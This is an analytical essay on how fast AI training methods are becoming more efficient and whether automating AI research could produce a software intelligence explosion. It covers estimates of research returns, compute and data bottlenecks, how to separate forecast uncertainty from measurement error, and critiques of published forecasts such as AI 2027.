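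Noise could hide a smaller break. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157, a range equal to about six months of progress at the recent rate. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

The indices also have breaks, though at other times, and the dispute about them resembles the one about loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI development. But each company sped up only once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

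Another user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in *dprkay's Shortform*. A line that jumps when Mythos, a larger family of models, arrives and then rises 1.63 times as steeply as before also fit the points quite well. With so few models, it is easy to mistake a one-off jump for a lasting change of pace, both here and in OpenAI's loss.

Ivanov measured how much capability can improve without a change in base-model loss. Among openly available reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed base-model loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. An efficiency estimate based only on loss would therefore miss about half of the improvement in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

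### The data that would separate the explanations

Cotra and colleagues also discuss what additional data would help interpret the curve. Based on the formula above, the essential missing figure is each model's training compute, and Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI had only scaled up, its models would lie on one smooth curve in that plot. Better methods or data would put the newer models below the curve of the older ones.

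Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 more than nine months later. If OpenAI published the compute used for each, the ratio would directly estimate the efficiency gain between them. To find how much of that gain came from methods and how much from data, OpenAI would have to train a model on new data using an old recipe, as Patel and Han did with small models.

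Losses per character instead of per token, on several kinds of text, would settle most of the doubts about the measurement. The dates when training finished would show how sharp the break was. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly from one model to the next, but if research has sped up, the loss should keep falling quickly even when compute grows at its usual pace.

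## Whether efficiency gains will continue

The faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and colleagues measured is by itself a poor guide to the future. AI companies employ far more researchers than they did a few years ago, so progress could stay fast even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Economists allow for this by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research that produced it. This ratio, called r, is central to the debate over whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more chips.

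### From research to efficiency

Researchers can make some gains only once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. To model the rising difficulty of finding new gains, he adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for economic growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In a simplified version, A is efficiency, R is research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive, and it is higher if ideas get harder to find quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

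$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If R stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. For the rate to stay steady, research input has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means that $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input. Therefore

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but researchers can estimate both growth rates. Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter that when the total research ever done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

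### Why the threshold is one

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If r is above one, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses this kind of runaway feedback loop. If r is below one, each improvement adds too few AI researchers to make up for the rising difficulty, and growth slows. If r is exactly one, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

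The estimate of r depends heavily on the measured rate of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that research input has been doubling every year. Then r is about 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2) if efficiency has been rising 3-fold a year, but about 0.7 (ln 1.6 / ln 2) if it has been rising 1.6-fold. Both rates are close to published estimates, since the regression by Ho and colleagues gave about 3 and the small-scale experiment by Patel and Han gave 1.57.

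The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take after AI took over the research, if the first took six months. The calculation uses a λ of 1, meaning no duplicated work. A lower λ would make the times change more slowly in both columns.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r is 1.6 | Months needed if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Third | 3.6 | 12 |
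| Fifth | 2.2 | 22 |
| Tenth | 0.6 | 116 |
| All ten | 25 | 398 |

Ten doublings, which make methods about a thousand times more efficient, take about two years with the higher r and 33 years with the lower one. With the higher r, the equation implies infinite efficiency after about 27 months, so it must stop applying before then. One obstacle is that training a model from scratch takes months, which makes a doubling every few weeks hard to achieve. Eth and Davidson think developers could find ways around this bottleneck.

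The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses while working. Most estimates of algorithmic progress concern training compute, so Tadepalli bases his own mainly on the cost of running models.

The threshold also assumes a fixed number of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from the rest of the economy, such as higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years.

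### Current estimates

Tadepalli compares his estimate with Eth and Davidson's and with those of three other groups. Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used data on computer chess. Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
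|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below one. The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as efficiency and what counts as research.

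Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, in natural logarithms, by research growth of 0.86, which gives an r of about 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on a science exam. The other three rates share the remaining half equally. Two are estimates of training efficiency growth, one for language models and one for computer vision, and the third is the 0.09 a year that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to scale-independent innovations. Without that third rate, r would be about 1.26.

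The 0.86 is the annual growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, equivalent to a 2.4-fold increase each year. If research input also includes the compute used for experiments, its growth rate rises to about 1.15 and r falls to 0.8. If research input instead means all research and engineering staff in the sector, which grew only about 23 per cent a year, r is above 4. The staffing figures start in late 2022, whereas the training estimates mostly cover earlier years.

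Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and r was above one in 56 per cent of them. His second condition for an explosion is that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns against treating that as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency progress mattered more than any other input. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

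Much of the earlier work assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year. Ho guesses 10-fold, and says that using this figure should raise estimates of r several-fold. The increase would be only about 2.1-fold, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain.

### How growing compute could inflate r

Some of the measured efficiency gain came from using existing methods in larger training runs, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers discover it when the largest runs use 10²² FLOP, then scale up a thousandfold to 10²⁵. If researchers use the 4-fold gain to calculate r, they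 attribute to research a gain that also required a thousand times more compute.

During a software intelligence explosion, compute would barely grow, so new methods would not get the boost that growing compute gave earlier ones. An estimate of r, the returns to software research, based on past data would then be too high. If larger training runs drove much of what looks like algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, limits on compute could slow that progress too.

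The effect could be large enough to change the answer. From those experiments, Forethought calculated doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months at a fixed budget. If research input doubles every year, r is 1.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The lower figure is uncertain, because it depends almost entirely on the transformer and would be different at another budget. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Davidson himself raised the possibility that progress would be half as fast with fixed training compute. He wrote that this would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

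The cost of running models, which Tadepalli's estimate weights most heavily, has a similar problem because developers can reduce it by using more compute for training. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about 10-fold. Adjusting for cheaper hardware doesn't remove this effect, and a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep increasing its training compute to get further reductions.

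### Comparing each model with the last one

By November, Davidson thought that scale dependence was probably only a small problem for r. He guessed that AI companies measure their own progress by comparing each new model with the previous one, perhaps every few months, instead of with a method from ten years ago. He argued that compute has little time to grow between two such models, so its growth can't inflate the measured gain very much.

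He illustrates this with another invented example. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or roughly 3 times.

That calculation still gives the new methods the benefit of a larger budget. To remove this advantage, the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain is 2.5 times. If research input doubles every year, the correction lowers r from about 1.6 to 1.3, which is still above one. (The unrounded gain in the first calculation is 3.3 times, which gives an r of 1.7.)

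More frequent comparisons would need a smaller correction. If training compute triples in a year, it grows by about a third in three months. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, training compute grew by a factor of more than five million over the 11 years they reconstruct.

Davidson's argument is sound for the kind of measurement he describes, but the published estimates of r mostly use other data. The regression by Ho and colleagues, for example, spans 11 years in which compute grew enormously. Davidson is defending figures that companies may have privately, such as the 10-fold yearly gains he has heard rumours about. He is guessing how companies calculated those gains, and the fall from 3 to 2.5 is only an illustration.

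He therefore asks companies to publish the data his post describes. His corrected calculation requires the scaling curve for last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's budget. To calculate r, outsiders would also need the growth in the company's research input over the same period. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman, a colleague there, argue for publishing such data.

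Even this test can't show how many new methods researchers would find if budgets stopped growing. The 2026 methods in the example came from a company whose budget was still rising, and its researchers may have needed the larger runs to discover them.

### When new methods appear only at larger scales

Tillman examined this problem in August 2026, in the Forethought analysis that gave the doubling times of 7 and 13 months. If a method's value didn't depend on scale, researchers would be drawing from a single pool of possible improvements. If it does, each range of compute has its own pool, which researchers can use only once training runs are large enough, and larger experiments also make good methods easier to recognise.

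With separate pools, the forecast for fixed compute could go down or up. It goes down if the future resembles the past, since past progress relied on growing compute budgets. But the pools already explored may be a poor guide to later ones. Tillman suggests that an explosion starting when training runs have reached 10³² FLOP might yield many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷. He gives general reasons for expecting more room for improvement at larger scales. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but humans can do many calculations that no other primate can. Such arguments are good grounds for being less certain about r, though they only weakly support a higher value.

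Tillman also assumes that the most important advances in post-training depend on scale, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it can't work well until the model can get some answers right.

Some proposals would slow algorithmic research while letting training runs grow. *AI 2040*, for example, would let the largest runs rise from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035. Tillman's analysis leads him to doubt that anyone could keep researchers from finding better methods under those conditions. He argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one in 2026 would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and its advantage would be obvious.

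Ho finds the overall effect on r unclear, because faster measured progress raises it and scale dependence lowers it. If the true rate is 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold and half of that growth depends on rising compute, the two corrections almost cancel. If only about a sixth does, as in Davidson's example, r ends up considerably higher than before. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the subject. Researchers could in principle get around the limit by finding methods that help a lot at current budgets, but he suspects that if such methods were easy to find, researchers would already have found them. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance that efficiency will improve roughly 100,000-fold in a year.

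### The compute needed to discover new methods

How much a method saves can depend on scale, and finding the method also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many changes that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

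In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute used doubled every year. But about half of the 36 would still have been possible under very strict limits, such as eight Nvidia H100 chips or no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

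A few innovations may account for most of the gains, so half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. The transformer, the most important innovation in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, took little compute to develop by current standards. Eight H100 chips could repeat the larger of its original translation runs in about two hours. Epoch AI's article on algorithmic progress concluded that the three largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that researchers first developed all three at tiny scale. The commenter accepts that the versions in use today probably came from larger experiments, but questions how much those refinements added.

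Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for less compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

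The estimate was 2.58 counting all research compute and −0.10, effectively zero, counting only experiments near the size of the largest training runs. These results support opposite conclusions, and data from four companies can't show which way of counting is right.

In a middle case, labour has a weight of one third in research input and experiment compute two thirds, which is roughly compute's share of research spending in the calculation by Ho and Whitfill. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only 26 per cent. Progress would keep speeding up only if r were above 3, instead of 1, and most published estimates are well below 3.

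The limit is less severe if small experiments are informative. As methods improve, training an experimental model to a given capability takes less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. That doesn't help if every important test has to be as large as a full training run. Eth and Davidson agree that compute-intensive experiments are a bottleneck but think workarounds could still allow an explosion. One obvious possible workaround is to choose experiments better, which gets more out of the same compute.

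Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, which made important improvements with limited hardware, including a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The example supports both sides of the debate, because the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would be the best way to make progress on the question. Companies could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

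### The supply of data

Developers have relied on rapidly growing amounts of training text, and that growth can't continue indefinitely. In the Forethought article from September 2026, Davidson argues that this matters less than it seems, because a more efficient method reaches the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text across experiments. He is more concerned about the data's quality and coverage.

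So far, developers have improved data by removing poor text and adding work close to the level of human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for its AI. Once AI is better than the experts, improving it further requires data better than anything people have produced. Davidson thinks AI could make such data by working longer on each demonstration, or by practising on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, but both approaches use scarce compute.

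AI that invents new methods will also have little material about them to learn from. Today's models understand the transformer well because they were trained on vast numbers of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A replacement invented by AI would have no such literature, and current models need far more examples than humans to learn something new. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing material itself, or developers could find ways for it to learn from fewer examples, but either would take time and effort.

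Davidson expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took. In the growth equation, an obstacle that slows every step by the same proportion lowers δ but leaves r unchanged. If each step takes 50 per cent longer, doublings that would have taken 6, 4.6 and 3.6 months take 9, 7 and 5.4 months, so progress still speeds up.

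This depends on the obstacle staying the same size. If better data gets harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human ability, β is higher and r is lower. Davidson notes that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. That is encouraging for mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but less so for judging which research ideas are promising.

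Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones if many came from better selection of existing text, as in Patel and Han's experiment, because that source of progress will eventually run out. Davidson accepts that forecasts, including his own, have been too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve. But developers in many areas have been getting closer to the level of human experts for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect is probably small.

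Better data could reduce the need for larger training runs. Ho suggests that developers might keep progress accelerating just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, though he adds that gains from data could also depend on scale.

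## Uncertainty about the past and uncertainty about the future

A forecast of efficiency gains can be wrong because the analyst misjudged how fast training has been improving, or because the pace changes after the forecast. Better measurement can in principle correct the first error, but it can't show what researchers will discover later.

### Four doubts about the record

A confidence interval reflects sampling error. Ho and colleagues would have estimated a somewhat different halving time from a different couple of hundred models. More models would reduce this error, but halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many independent observations. Researchers can add recent models by testing openly available ones. Developers published few models before 2017, so the main way to add data for those years is to train the old designs again.

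A confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from researchers' choices of method, which can matter just as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR changed the analysis, for example the way it estimated how hard the tests were, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the confidence interval.

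More data of the same kind doesn't reduce bias. If developers with large budgets also tend to have better or worse methods, a bigger collection of published models gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. Researchers can address this by running experiments in which they choose the methods and the compute themselves, as Patel and Han did for small runs. For large runs, the most useful evidence probably already exists in the records of AI companies, which routinely compare training recipes before committing to an expensive run.

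Outsiders can rarely see those records. METR saw some of them, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR ruled out a change in the growth of training compute as the explanation for the speed-up, and that the public version omits the specific evidence for this. Readers would need that evidence to tell whether the speed-up came from better methods or larger training runs. Publishing it might not have settled the question, because METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

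No experiment could settle whether the LSTM or the dense transformer is the right reference model for the series of unchanging transformers that Gundlach and colleagues describe, because the choice is more a matter of definition than of fact. Researchers can already address this by stating which definition they use. A range that pools several definitions will stay wide however much data they collect, and readers can easily mistake that width for ignorance about the facts.

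More funding could most directly reduce the uncertainty about extrapolating to untested scales. Much of the reconstructed gain since 2012 depends on how an LSTM would perform with over 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody has trained one near that size. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, one Nvidia H100 chip would need about 12 million hours for such a run. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would take only about 700 hours and would still be far larger than any of the LSTM runs behind the estimate. An LSTM would probably use the chip less efficiently, so both runs would take longer. A university could therefore check today whether the LSTM's curve stays straight over a few more orders of magnitude. For runs larger than anyone can now afford, uncertainty about scale is already uncertainty about the future.

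### Two doubts about what comes next

Even if researchers had no doubts about the past record, they wouldn't know whether the process that produced the trend will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, each with a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. Moore's law held for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster and faster as new techniques arrived.

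An engineer in 1960 had excellent records of aircraft speeds, with almost no sampling error. Extending those records in a straight line would still have given a badly wrong forecast, because the practical limits that stopped the trend had nothing to do with how well it had been measured.

Evidence about the process that produces training efficiency gains is indirect. Researchers estimate r to try to determine whether each gain takes more staff and experiments than the last. They can also examine how much of the recent gain came from one-off corrections. No evidence available today could show whether another innovation as large as the transformer remains to be found.

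The other doubt is how much compute, staff, data and AI labour developers will have. We can partly predict compute a couple of years ahead. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so companies are already building much of the capacity they will use in 2028. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much.

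That is slower than the recent growth of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while if developers train for longer or put more of their chips into one run, and Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. But an analyst who extends the past rate of efficiency gains is also making an assumption about these inputs, usually without mentioning it.

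### Why a confidence interval is not a forecast interval

A confidence interval for a past halving time describes an average over years that have already happened. To turn it into a forecast, an analyst has to add the possibility that the average will be different from now on. Let ρ be the number of times a year that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved in the past, and let Δ be the difference between that rate and the average rate over the next h years. The gain G over those years is

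$$\log_2 G = h(\rho + \Delta)$$

If the error in ρ is unrelated to Δ, the variance of the forecast is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log_2 G) = h^2(s^2 + \tau^2)$$

where s is the standard error of the past rate and τ is the standard deviation of the change the analyst considers possible. The confidence interval contains only s. Anyone who uses it as a forecast interval has set τ to zero, which amounts to certainty that the pace won't change.

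Suppose the measured rate is 1.5 halvings a year, or one every eight months, with a standard error s of 0.4. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is then about 5 to 17 months. If the pace can't change (τ = 0), the gain over three years will be between 4.4 and 116 times. If τ is also 0.4, the range widens to between 2.3 and 227 times. If researchers later measured the past rate perfectly, s would fall to zero, but the forecast interval would narrow only to between 4.4 and 116 times, because the future pace would still be uncertain.

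The value of τ must come from judgement or from the record of how often similar trends have changed pace, not from the dataset that produced s. The models that Ho and colleagues studied also end in 2023, so applying their eight-month estimate to 2026 is a three-year projection, even when it is stated in the present tense.

### Two analysts with the same forecast

Suppose that Ana believes the compute needed for a fixed performance has been halving every 8 months, but expects progress to be half as fast from now on. Ben believes it has been halving every 16 months and expects no change. Both therefore use a halving time of 16 months for the next three years, and both forecast a gain of

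$$2^{36/16} \approx 4.8$$

Ana and Ben make identical forecasts but disagree widely about the past. Ana thinks methods became about 23 times as efficient over the last three years, while Ben thinks they became 4.8 times as efficient. Researchers could check this by training models with a three-year-old recipe and a current one over the same range of compute budgets. At the scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, a 23-fold gain would lower the reducible loss at a given budget by about 25 per cent and a 4.8-fold gain would lower it by about 13 per cent, a difference that a careful experiment could detect.

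The result would correct one analyst's view of the past. If the analysts kept their expectations about whether the pace would change, they would no longer agree about the future.

| Past halving time found by the experiment | Ana's new three-year forecast | Ben's new three-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8 (unchanged) | 23 |
| 16 months | 2.2 | 4.8 (unchanged) |

The experiment can't test Ana's belief that progress is about to slow down, so she has to wait to see whether it does. Both analysts expect a gain of about 1.7 times over the next year. If that happens, both forecasts will be right, even though one analyst is wrong about the past. If the gain is 2.8 times, the slowdown Ana expected hasn't arrived. Ben will also have been wrong, but he will need the comparison of old and new recipes to tell whether he misjudged the past or the pace has doubled.

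Waiting a year also gives a weaker test than looking back over three years. A gain of 1.7 times lowers the reducible loss by about 5 per cent and a gain of 2.8 times lowers it by about 9 per cent, so a small measurement error could hide the difference. Ana could make her forecast testable sooner by explaining why she expects a slowdown. If she expects one because companies will have fewer new chips, chip sales and construction plans may show that she is wrong before any efficiency data does.

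### What past gains followed

Separating the past from the future works well for Ana and Ben because both describe progress as a rate per year. But gains may instead have followed the growth of compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, or the amount of research. Training compute and research staff both grew quickly while efficiency improved, so the record fits all three accounts about equally well.

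To see how much this matters, suppose efficiency has tripled every year while training compute grew fivefold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, rates close to published estimates. The table shows how much efficiency would improve over the next three years if past gains followed only one of the three.

| What past gains followed | Compute and staff grow as before | Compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year | Compute stops growing | Staff numbers stop growing |
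|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Training compute | 27 | 6.5 | 1 | 27 |
| Research staff | 27 | 27 | 27 | 5 |

(The 5 in the last row comes from the growth equation for research, assuming no duplicated work.)

These are pure cases, and the truth is probably a mixture. The gain of 1, for instance, is too pessimistic, since new methods can help even at a fixed budget. But all three accounts give exactly the same past rate, and their predictions differ only if compute or staff stops growing as before. Even a perfect measurement of the yearly rate therefore could not distinguish them.

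Whether past gains depended on scale therefore determines what a projection must assume. If they followed compute, forecasting efficiency requires forecasting compute first, whereas if they followed research, it requires forecasting staff and how much work AI will do. An analyst who extends a past yearly rate is making the assumption in the first row of the table, perhaps without noticing.

Distinguishing between the accounts requires evidence from cases where compute, staff and time don't move together. The fixed-budget results that Davidson wants companies to publish would help, and companies could release them now. If the growth of training compute slows in the next few years, outsiders will get a rougher version of the same test.

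Published projections differ on this point even when they start from the same rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has efficiency tripling every year, but its projection for the coming decade assumes that efficiency improves only while training compute keeps growing. Training compute grows another 10,000-fold, which takes about six years at 4.5-fold a year, and efficiency improves 835-fold in that time. If efficiency kept tripling for the whole decade, it would improve 59,000-fold, which is 70 times as much from the same measured past rate.

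The choice also affects how errors combine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth rates of hardware, investment and efficiency to get about tenfold growth in effective compute each year, and warns that the uncertainty in each rate compounds. Physical compute accounts for about fourfold growth, which leaves 2.5-fold for efficiency. If compute growth fell to twofold and efficiency gains stayed the same, the total would be fivefold. But if efficiency gains depend on compute growth, they would fall to about 1.6-fold a year and the total to 3.2-fold. In that case, the errors in the two rates are not independent, because slower compute growth than expected would also reduce efficiency gains.

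### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites a 2024 study to estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of roughly two to six per year. This range matches the preprint by Ho and colleagues, whose interval corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year, but not the much wider interval in the version they published later in 2024. The report does not give a confidence level for its range.

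The body of the chapter describes the range as historical and adds that experts disagree about whether such growth is sustainable, especially beyond 2030. But the summary at the start of the chapter gives the same range as a projection, with training methods expected to use compute "two to six times more efficiently each year". It doesn't widen the range to account for the added uncertainty of a forecast. Readers who stop at the summary, as many policymakers presumably do, can't tell that the range is based on earlier models.

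Efficiency gains of two to six times a year compound to between 32-fold and almost 7,800-fold over five years, even if the pace stays constant.

The chapter also assumes that efficiency improves with time or research rather than with compute. It concludes that if disappointing revenues led companies to cut investment, capability gains would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress. But if past efficiency gains followed growth in compute, the cut would slow algorithmic progress too. The four OECD scenarios deal with the future better because they treat stagnation, slower progress, continued progress and acceleration as all plausible by 2030. However, they cover AI progress in general and don't give a separate efficiency rate for each case.

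Other policy work drops the range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a rate of about three times a year from Ho and colleagues and calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. With the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months, the answer ranges from about 360 to 3,000 chips. Inspectors who want to catch every dangerous training run would need to plan for the low end of that range, which a single central figure leaves out.

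### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The introduction lists trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes among the scenario's sources. It gives no past rate of efficiency gains and no interval for one. The scenario assumes much more than a continuation of past trends, since AI takes over coding and then research, which speeds up progress.

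A story like this presents one path with no range around it, which makes measurement and projection hard to separate. Many readers also took it for a central forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year if the distribution has a long tail of later dates, which a single path can't show.

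The scenario's precision did make it easy to check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Even this simple comparison depended on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent in February.

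Their post separates measurement from projection. They calculated that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They didn't expect that pace simply to continue, because they thought growth in training compute and human research labour would slow, leaving aside any help from AI. A reader who disagrees with their compute forecast can keep the measured pace and change only the projection.

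The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, has since published regular forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened its estimate of the time it takes for the length of task that AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. It separately revised the level of capability needed for automated coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged a weakness in this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. People who accept the same measurements disagree strongly about whether task length will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, so their forecasts can differ enormously.

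### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. The past rate they rely on most is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. This estimate includes the effect of any extra compute, unlike an efficiency halving time. They report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

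METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it historically would have been. They then use several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What the method assumes will continue | Forecast |
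|---|---|---|
| Skill at choosing research directions | The recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in staff productivity | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | The recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of research for each point on a capability index | A steady rise in the effect of each extra point | July or December 2027 |
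| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 times | AI speeds up research further as it improves | February 2027 |

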